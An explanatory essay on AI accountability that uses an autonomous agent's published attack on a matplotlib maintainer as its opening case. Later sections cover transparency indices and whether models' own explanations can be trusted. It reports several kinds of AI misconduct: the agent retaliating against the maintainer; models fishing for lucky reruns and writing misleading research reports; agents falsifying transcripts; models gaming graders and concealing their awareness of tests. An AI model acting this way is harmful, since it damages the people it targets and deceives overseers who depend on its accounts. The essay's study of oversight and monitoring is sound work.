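In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had written up so that a newcomer could learn from it. Shambaugh rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions.

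The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog. It accused him of prejudice and linked to the post from the discussion of its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of blog posts, cites activity records showing that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

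Nobody could tell who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machine, and it had its own accounts and a human-sounding name. The operator came forward after six days but never gave a name. Shambaugh's account is therefore consistent with that of Nguyen and colleagues, who write that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week.

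The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator claimed to have mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

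The agent's personality came from a text file called a "soul" document, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right. The file also invited the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the instruction about not standing down was added, so either the operator or the agent may have written it. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he gives evidence for each possibility, including evidence against the one he favours.

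In the anonymous statement, the operator gave an account of sorts, explaining what had happened and trying to excuse it. But nobody could verify the explanation or impose consequences on someone without a name. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

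When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh regards this as an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be angry with. The original incident also involved false material produced by AI, but there was no publisher or reporter with a reputation to lose.

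### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues use the matplotlib case to argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable regardless of effort. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". Most researchers instead treat the four barriers as obstacles that better standards, audits and institutions can remove.

They start from the idea that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Knowing how to run a company does not make someone a director; only an institution's rules can do that. Institutions likewise give accountability to those they expect to be able to answer. If an arrangement includes nobody who fits this description, nobody in it can be accountable, and more auditing will not change that.

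To find out what such arrangements look like, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from their own broader project. They identified 20 themes in nine categories. Some are structural, such as responsibility spread across a supply chain. Others are technological, such as systems that act too fast for anyone to supervise, or normative, such as companies shifting blame onto users. The conditions also reinforce one another. For example, a longer supply chain makes a failure harder to trace and gives each company more opportunities to blame another. Two themes came only from the interviews. Some interviewees asserted that nobody can sanction an AI system, without giving a legal or philosophical reason, and some people who build AI systems are unaware of the accountability standards that apply to them.

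Nguyen and colleagues then turned the themes into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's report and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring too readily to the system, people arguing that it was too complex to govern, and profit coming before accountability. They acknowledge that OpenClaw was the most autonomous publicly documented system, so the high count may partly reflect their choice of case.

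The count is also a weaker measure of the gap's size than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues marked OpenClaw down because the agent is neither a legal nor a natural person and cannot learn from consequences as a person would. All of this was also true of Air Canada's chatbot, yet Moffatt still won his case against the airline. These conditions matter only when no person or company is available to answer in the system's place.

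Nguyen and colleagues also use "regardless of effort" in a narrow sense. They mean effort within an existing arrangement, and they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. They place the conditions on a continuum. Existing measures can deal with some, such as unclear roles inside a company. Most would need new rules or incentives, which the people who benefit from the current ones may resist. Only the conditions that depend on capacities AI systems lack, such as the ability to experience punishment, are impossible to overcome, and the remedy for those is to make a human liable or restrict the use of the system. The argument is a good reason not to try to hold software accountable, but it does not show that the accountability problem in the matplotlib case was impossible to fix.

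### Would a duty to identify operators have been enough?

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce. The table shows what would and would not have changed if GitHub had required every agent's operator to register under a verified name, and had agreed to disclose that name to anyone with a serious complaint.

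| Problem in the matplotlib case | Would registration have solved it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew whom to ask | Yes |
| The agent passed for a human | Yes, if its profile had to say it was an AI agent |
| There was nobody to sue | Largely, as the operator is a person |
| Nobody could establish why it wrote the attack | No, that would take logs and a history of the soul document |
| It published before anyone could intervene | No, that would take approval before publication |
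| The software's licence disclaimed all liability | No |

Registration would have closed the most serious gap, because Shambaugh could have put his questions to a named person. That person might not have been able to answer them all, since the operator said they did not know why the agent wrote the post. In a lawsuit, Shambaugh might also have had to show that the operator was careless. The instruction to respond without asking would have helped him, but he knows of it only because the operator chose to disclose it.

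The duty would also be easy to evade. An operator could give an agent an account that looks human and never register it, and some commercial agents already resemble ordinary browser traffic. Platforms could catch some of these, as matplotlib's maintainers recognised this one, but no provider could cut off people who run open models on their own computers. Registration would probably work better on careless operators, who have little reason to hide, than on malicious ones. If Shambaugh's odds are about right, this operator was more careless than malicious.

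Victims can be compensated before the operator is found. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares ordinary lawsuits with immunity for companies that take precautions and with no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. A no-fault scheme might have compensated Shambaugh while the operator was still anonymous. But the operator would not have had to explain anything, so such a scheme fills the gap in liability without providing accountability.

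### Could the AI system itself be the actor?

If no human can be found to answer for the work, one option is to make the system answer. Kun comes close to this in a diagram of accountability as a sequence of steps. The sequence starts with a user delegating a task to an AI agent, continues with the usual questioning, judgement and sanction, and ends with an update to the AI. Kun allows that a party responsible for the AI may do the debating, so it is unclear from the diagram who the actor is.

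The last step offers a possible reply to the objection that nobody can punish software. Kun holds that sanctions are only a tool and that the real purpose of accountability is to steer future behaviour. If so, retraining a system might serve the same purpose as punishment, without the system feeling anything. But a person or company has to do the retraining, and the forum then needs to reach them. MJ Rathbun apologised without committing anyone to anything and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, immediately carried on submitting code to other projects.

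Others have proposed making AI systems legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, opposed the idea three months later. It argued that liability encourages manufacturers to prevent harm, and that they could lose this incentive if the robot were liable instead.

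The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow a legal person with software in charge and no human owner. Someone would set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever an autonomous system decides, and then resign as its only member. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, doubts that this method would work but agrees that an AI system could effectively control a company by other means.

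Such a company could own property, buy insurance and pay damages, so personhood could solve part of the liability problem. It is less clear that personhood would create accountability. When an ordinary company is fined, its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, and those people can change what the company does. If a company had no human owners or managers, a fine would take only the company's own funds. Its creator could also blame it as a separate legal person, roughly as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

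A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner. This rule is sensible as long as the person harmed can find out who owns the AI system.

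## What does transparency add to accountability, and where does it fall short?

A loan applicant who is refused can only complain about what she knows. If the bank does not tell her that it uses AI, she can ask why it turned her down, but she won't think to ask whether a model took her postcode into account. Transparency lets those who hold an organisation to account ask better questions, but it does not oblige anyone to answer them.

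In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) treat transparency as the starting point for accountability. In their terms, an organisation "pushes" information about an automated system by making it available without waiting for a request. Someone who wants to understand or challenge the system then has to "pull" out whatever else they need. The pushed information can't affect the organisation unless somebody can find it, understand it, ask a question that the organisation must answer, judge the answer and make the organisation act.

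Transparency often fails to produce accountability because nobody understands what has been disclosed. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) point out in *Transparent to whom?* that an organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code without being transparent if the relevant audience cannot follow them. They conclude that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience, meaning people who are interested in the algorithm and able to scrutinise it. For a credit-scoring model, that audience is more likely to be a consumer group or a journalist than someone who has just been refused a loan.

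### Disclosure without accountability, and the reverse

Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence", and Meta's emissions reporting is an example. Meta estimates that training its Llama 4 model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, but it also reports a figure of zero, on the grounds that it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the other American technology giants it studied disclosed anything about the environmental impact of building its flagship model. Meta was therefore more open about this than its closest competitors, but a reader who doubts that zero is the right figure cannot make the company reply.

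Accountability is also possible without public transparency. Suppose a banking regulator inspects a bank's scoring model in confidence, questions the staff, finds that the model unlawfully marks down people from certain districts, and orders the bank to withdraw it. The regulator has held the bank to account, although the public learns nothing. The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models lean towards this kind of accountability. Wan and colleagues write that the AI Act requires these developers to disclose little publicly apart from a summary of their training data. The code of practice that accompanies the Act only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document.

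The inspection makes the bank accountable to the regulator but not to the applicant, who may never learn that a faulty model rejected her. Still, the regulator gets information the bank would not have volunteered. Williams and colleagues argue that accountability turns transparency from an aspiration into an enforceable requirement, because without it a company can fail to be transparent and face no consequences.

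### Facts, explanations and justifications

The bank could publish facts about its system, explain one decision, or justify using the system at all. The applicant's objection determines which of these she needs.

| Her objection | What she needs |
|---|---|
| The bank never said that it used AI | Published facts about the system |
| The score may rest on someone else's credit record | An explanation of her own refusal |
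| The model may treat people from her district unfairly | Results for many applicants, which someone else may have to examine |
| No bank should lend on the basis of such a score | A justification for using the system |

She most urgently needs an explanation of why she was refused, because it may let her correct a mistake or apply again with a better chance. But she needs some published facts first, or she won't know what to ask. If the explanation is accurate and she still thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs the justification.

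The law does not always clearly separate explaining how a system works from explaining an individual decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 interpretation by Sandra Wachter and others that this means information about how the system works in general. On that reading, a bank could send every applicant the same description. Individual refusals are easier to explain with some models than others. In a linear model, for example, each extra year of credit history changes the score by the same amount, so the bank can tell an applicant exactly how much her short history lowered her score.

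A good explanation does not by itself make a system accountable, although people often treat explanation and accountability as the same. *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a cash machine run by two programs. The first takes the customer's typed input and passes it to the second, which converts it into a number. If she types "one hundred" in words, the second program fails and can report only that it found a letter instead of a digit. This explanation is correct but useless for fixing the problem, because the second program has no information about where the text came from or what it was for. Only the first program has the context needed to respond by asking her to type the amount again.

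Baldoni and colleagues conclude that a system needs accountability as well as explanations. Whoever gives the account must have had control over the process and know enough about the situation. They study software that recovers from its own faults, so both parties in their example are programs and neither faces a sanction. But the example also applies to the bank. The department that runs the model can correctly explain, "Your score was 540," but that doesn't help an applicant whose credit record contains an error made elsewhere. This example assumes that the explanation is accurate, which is doubtful when an AI system generates it.

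### Ten limits of transparency

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which concern what happens after disclosure. Exposure has little effect on organisations that are not vulnerable to public shame, such as data brokers, which trade in personal information. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare information for themselves, and the loan applicant is unlikely to have the time and training to study several banks' models. There is also little good evidence that openness makes people trust an organisation more.

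Organisations can also disclose information in ways that hide what matters. An organisation that must hand over its records can print hundreds of reams of paper so that nobody finds the important page. Professionals who want to keep their expertise exclusive may pretend to be open while hiding their actual practices.

Other limits would remain even if everyone were honest. People can see the parts of a system without understanding how it behaves, and sometimes even its makers do not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had full access to the system and still could not say precisely where the problem lay. Access to code is especially unlikely to help, since discrimination usually emerges from training and may not be visible in the code, as Kemper and Kolkman note. Systems also change. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that providers update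 models and deployers alter the data and instructions around them, so a system may be different a week after a regulator inspects it.

The remaining two limits matter for deciding who should see which information. Transparency can harm people, and debates about it tend to offer a false choice between total secrecy and total openness.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of only inside it. At the bank, this would mean finding out how loan officers use the scores, who chose the cut-off and whether anyone can overrule the model. They also suggest asking whether anyone understands a system well enough for an organisation to deploy it at all, which is close to asking the organisation to justify using it. These questions are better than asking what the code does, but the bank would still have to disclose something before anyone could answer them. The ten limits are therefore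 a stronger argument against relying on publication alone than against publishing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on how companies and regulators measure AI capabilities, takes a similar position, calling transparency a weak instrument of governance but a precondition for stronger ones.

### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator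 and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then invited the companies to respond.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

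The average score lost nearly all of its 2024 gain in 2025, but at least part of that drop came from changes in the scoring and in which companies were included, rather than from companies becoming less open. Several indicators were stricter in 2025. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added four companies that all scored 32 or less, and without them the average would have been about 49.

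Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs stated how much data it had trained on. Neither company disclosed the same information about its flagship model in 2025. Cases like these are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average, because the indicator was the same in both years.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, while the six that did not averaged 25. A company writing its own report can reveal things outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff. Discussing the provisional scores with the researchers then raised a company's score by 9.71 points on average. Companies that decline to write reports may simply be more secretive, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups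 on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that taking part in the index explains much of the overall difference.

The index team acts somewhat like a forum, since it questions companies, listens to their objections and publishes a verdict. But companies don't have to answer. Only seven of the 23 approached in 2025 agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Anthropic answered that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, and the only consequence was a lower score.

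Companies are much more willing to publish rules for using their models than facts about how people use them. They earned 69 percent of the available points for acceptable-use policies, but only 25 percent for usage data and 29 percent for impact. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, and Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points for impact at all. Even a company with a perfect impact score would not have told the loan applicant much, because most of the seven impact indicators are about which products use a model and who the customers are. Only one concerns an assessment of effects, and it covers only benefits.

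A high transparency score also does not prove good conduct. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on what they disclose after releasing a model, states that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct.

The index had no 2026 edition by early December 2026, but other researchers have used its criteria. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the index's 2025 indicators to what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, across successive models. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, examined how 13 organisations publicly document the impacts of their models in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) and found uneven progress.

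### What disclosure costs, and who should see what

Google gave Wan and colleagues unusually specific reasons for withholding information. It said that figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods and, combined with other details, help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also worried that people who knew the sources of its training data could plant harmful material in them. Other motives are harder to defend. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies say less about risks than about capabilities because they fear liability. A company has good reason to withhold evidence that could be used against it, but a forum would want to see that evidence.

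IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but Google might lose more by doing so. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model probably has more secrets worth protecting. IBM also has more to gain from disclosure. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, companies are most open with customers who can buy elsewhere, which fits the argument that transparency depends on accountability.

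The security argument for withholding information is sometimes overstated. Google and Anthropic disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure, even though both cite security when withholding other information. But some details are dangerous to publish. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci refused to reveal the details of his submarine because he feared people would use it to kill.

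In the loan case, privacy is the hardest problem. To find out whether the model treats the applicant's district unfairly, somebody has to compare her application with thousands of others. The bank cannot publish those without exposing the finances of everyone who applied.

The usual reply is to disclose different things to different forums. Ananny and Crawford contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of Afghan war records with only some redactions, with Edward Snowden, who gave secret files to journalists he trusted and let them decide what the public needed to know. The bank could likewise give the applicant the reasons for her refusal, let a regulator or auditor examine the model and the case files in confidence, and publish what the system is for and how often it makes mistakes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes a similar split for tests of AI models. Companies that rely on these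 tests to show compliance would disclose who designed the questions and whether any had leaked into the training data, but not necessarily the questions still in use.

Tiers also suit people's different information needs. In a survey in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), product teams rank what they would value when choosing a model for a chatbot. The options include features that help users, such as sources and confidence levels, along with information about training data and comparisons with other models. A regulator would probably rank them differently.

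Partnership on AI objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure "behind closed doors", and that private disclosure alone cannot produce the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. This is a serious objection because the public has to trust the inspector when inspections are confidential. Outsiders have no way of telling whether the regulator is short of staff or too friendly with the banks.

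Tiered disclosure can therefore protect trade secrets and privacy, but the regulator then owes the public an account of its own work. It would at least have to publish which systems it inspected, what standard it applied and what it concluded. This would reveal very little about how the bank's model works, and it would let the applicant ask the regulator why it approved the model that turned her down.

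## Can an AI system's own explanation of its conduct be trusted?

If a bank uses an AI agent to decide on loans, a regulator can ask the agent why it refused an application and get a fluent reply within seconds. A false reply would read as well as a true one. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the tone of a language model's answer does not indicate whether anything supports it.

### Three kinds of account

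Suppose the agent has refused an applicant. Before deciding, it wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and concluded that her credit history was too short. It gave the same reason when a credit officer later asked for an explanation. But the bank's servers had recorded every step the agent took, including a search for default rates in her district. The agent did not mention that search in its reasoning or its explanation.

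| Account | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | What the model put into words as it worked, sometimes including a plan to cheat | That these considerations decided the answer, or that nothing else did |
| Explanation given afterwards | What the model can report about its conduct | That the reasons are the real ones and not just plausible |
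| Records kept outside the model | What the system did, when and with what data | Why the system did it |

Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because the model produces the answer with that text as input, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. The model writes the later explanation from the conversation so far, and may only be working out what a sensible lender would say. Still, the explanation is not necessarily invented. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on getting models to reveal what they know, cites experiments suggesting that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack, and that their self-reports are causally linked to their internal states.

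The bank's records prove that the agent looked up the default rates, but not that the rates affected its decision. Their reliability also depends on how well they are protected against tampering. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after AI agents broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI test in July 2026, the evaluation group METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

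### How researchers test stated reasons

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if the steps it describes match the ones the model used to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that those steps are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for behaviour that the stated reasons cannot account for.

One common test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful uses a planted hint. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. The researcher then repeats the question, adding that a professor favours C, and the model switches to C. If the new reasoning mentions the professor, it is faithful in that respect. If it gives only subject-matter reasons for C, it leaves out what probably changed the answer. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the test has to cover many questions.

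The test detects only one kind of omission. An explanation that mentions the professor may still leave out something else. If the model sticks with B despite the hint, the test can't show whether its explanation is faithful.

The approach goes back to work published in 2023, which *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt, such as the right answer to every sample question being A, and then rationalise that answer. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. An answer that stays the same when the stated reasoning is damaged may not have depended on that reasoning. The 2024 paper also cites the criticism that most of these tests measure whether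 a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how the model works inside.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more candid about ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore used standard questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to a question and its reverse. If a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and argues differently for each answer, at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

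*Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, discusses evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning, a problem that varied sharply between model families. A company that quotes a single faithfulness score should therefore disclose which model and which tasks it tested.

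Suppose a model's reasoning mentioned the hint in four cases out of five. An overseer could use that reasoning to look for problems, because it would usually contain the relevant clue. But the bank could not use it to prove that the applicant's district played no part in the decision to refuse her.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful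 monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### When models write up their own research

Hint experiments test whether a model discloses one small influence. The research group Epoch AI has compared models' accounts of much longer work with records of what the models did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new method for training language models. Neither model had internet access or had seen the benchmark, a method from a recent paper.

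Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye adjusted for its method being slower and excluded gains that did not come from the method. Fable's method achieved no improvement. Both models then repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

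Fable's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were and barely acknowledged the work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say neither write-up was directly untrue. An overseer could therefore have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. The most useful document would have been a complete list of the training runs, including failed ones.

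GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, scored higher by partly rebuilding that paper's method. It never said it was doing this, but the records show that it searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation.

Fable's working transcript was more candid than its write-up. This supports asking for the original reasoning as well as the finished report, even though the hint experiments show that such reasoning can leave things out. Owen and Bye do not know whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. An overseer can reject the results without knowing which, but the answer matters for deciding how to correct the model. The experiment covered only one research task, so it cannot show how often models' reports are misleading.

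### Training a model to confess

A model might report its faults more reliably if its developer rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is asked for a second output, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

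A separate model then scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the misconduct.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count the words properly but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which might have fooled a careless grader. In its confession it admitted that the counts were wrong.

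Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess to is higher. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 22 percent of its violations.

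OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which seemed to improve while getting worse. OpenAI trained the model's confessions with the same weak grader, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a coherent story that will convince a judge.

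That may become less true as models get better at predicting which lies will succeed. An admission is also much easier to check than a denial. If the loan agent confesses that it used the applicant's district, the bank can look for the search in its records. If the agent reports that it did nothing wrong, the bank has to re-examine the whole decision to check this, and so does whoever is grading the confession during training. A confession is therefore good evidence of a fault, but the lack of a confession is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

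Most of the missed faults in OpenAI's tests had an innocent explanation, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but if the agent has unknowingly mixed up the applicant's record with someone else's, even a perfectly honest confession will leave the error out. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and says that confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it.

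Confessions are also hard to reconcile with accountability, which requires the possibility of consequences. The method works because the model is not penalised during training for anything it confesses. Penalising it for what it admits could teach it to admit less. The developer can still face consequences. A regulator could require the developer to fix the faults that confessions reveal, provided the fix does not penalise the model for confessing.

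*Split Personality Training* proposes another way to get an honest report, which is to have a removable add-on to the model produce it. The add-on is switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the add-on cannot change that work. The paper also cites research by Li and others, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models became more likely to admit to hidden objectives in other tests.

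### Comparing stated reasons with internal activity

Anthropic has developed a way to check what a model writes against what happens inside it. A language model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses one copy of the model to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If the reconstruction is close, the text has probably captured some of the information in the activation.

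The results suggest that models sometimes recognise a safety test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The translated activations showed signs of this awareness 16 percent of the time, though Claude never mentioned the suspicion in its reasoning. The figure was 26 percent on a benchmark of ordinary programming problems, but under 1 percent in real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data. That low rate makes it less likely that the method finds suspicion everywhere.

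Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data that had caused the motive, automated auditors using the method identified it in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors using other tools.

The translations can be wrong. In one example, a translation included a false claim that the conversation contained a phrase about a white jacket. Researchers can catch such errors by rereading the conversation, but false claims about the model's thinking are much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training rewards translations from which the activation can be rebuilt and does not directly reward faithfulness. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. Translating every word of a long transcript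 also takes too much computation.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies the inner workings of models. By December 2026, it had moved away from trying to explain them completely and towards safety work with earlier benefits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

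A more basic obstacle for the bank is that it needs access to the model's activations, which it will not have if it rents a closed model from another company. It would then have to ask the provider to run the check, and the provider may want the model to look good.

### A true explanation can be a bad reason

If all these checks indicate that the agent refused the applicant because of her district, its explanation is faithful, but it does not justify the refusal. It may even be the best evidence that the bank broke the law. Chaturvedi and colleagues call explanation without accountability "description without judgement". Similarly, Fable's remark about its reruns was apparently an accurate account of what the model was doing, and it was also a reason to reject the results.

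Conversely, the agent might cite the applicant's short credit history, which would have been a good reason to refuse her, when it actually relied on her district. The bank might argue that this makes no difference because she would have been refused either way, but it has to show that this claim is true. If it is false, she could spend two years building up a credit history and then be refused again.

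Language models are particularly good at producing justifications, so it is easy to mistake a persuasive justification for evidence that a decision was right. If an agent refuses an applicant, an overseer can ask it to defend approving the same applicant and compare the two arguments. If both are persuasive, the agent's ability to argue for the refusal is very weak evidence that the refusal was right.

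### What to ask for besides the model's word

Often the most useful request is for a rerun, in which the bank submits the same application with a different district and checks whether the decision changes. Kun describes how researchers have long tested landlords for discrimination by sending them pairs of very similar people who differ in one characteristic, such as ethnicity. Software is easier to test because the bank can submit exactly the same application hundreds of times, which it could never do with a human loan officer.

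The bank needs to repeat the test because the agent's decisions may vary by chance. It also needs the model version and instructions used at the time, or it will be testing a different system. A negative result is not conclusive, since the agent might infer the applicant's district from her employer or her branch.

The overseer should also ask for records that the agent could not edit, covering what it looked up, which tools it used and any attempts it abandoned. The overseer can then check the agent's reasoning and later explanation against these records for omissions, such as the search for default rates. If the bank wants to rely on the reasoning itself, it should produce test results showing how often this model's stated reasons reflect how it actually reached similar decisions.

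How much checking an AI system's explanation needs depends on what is at stake. A credit officer who wants to know why an AI agent flagged a missing document can reasonably accept its explanation and look at the file. A regulator investigating discrimination should use the agent's explanation only as a lead, and not close the case because the agent denies having considered the applicant's district.

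## What methods exist for assessing accountability?

A regulator can find out whether a bank's AI system treated an applicant unfairly by rerunning the application with only the applicant's district changed. It is harder to establish whether the bank is accountable for its lending in general, because that depends on what the bank tells people, whose questions it answers and what happens when it is wrong. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart observed in *Does Public Accountability Work?* (2008) that people tend to argue about such matters from impressions and recent events because they lack a convincing yardstick.

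Researchers have proposed several methods for assessing accountability. Some measure the relation between an actor and the forum it answers to. Others check an organisation's procedures, count events while its AI system is running, or look for conditions that would leave nobody accountable. An organisation can do well on one method and badly on another.

### The accountability cube

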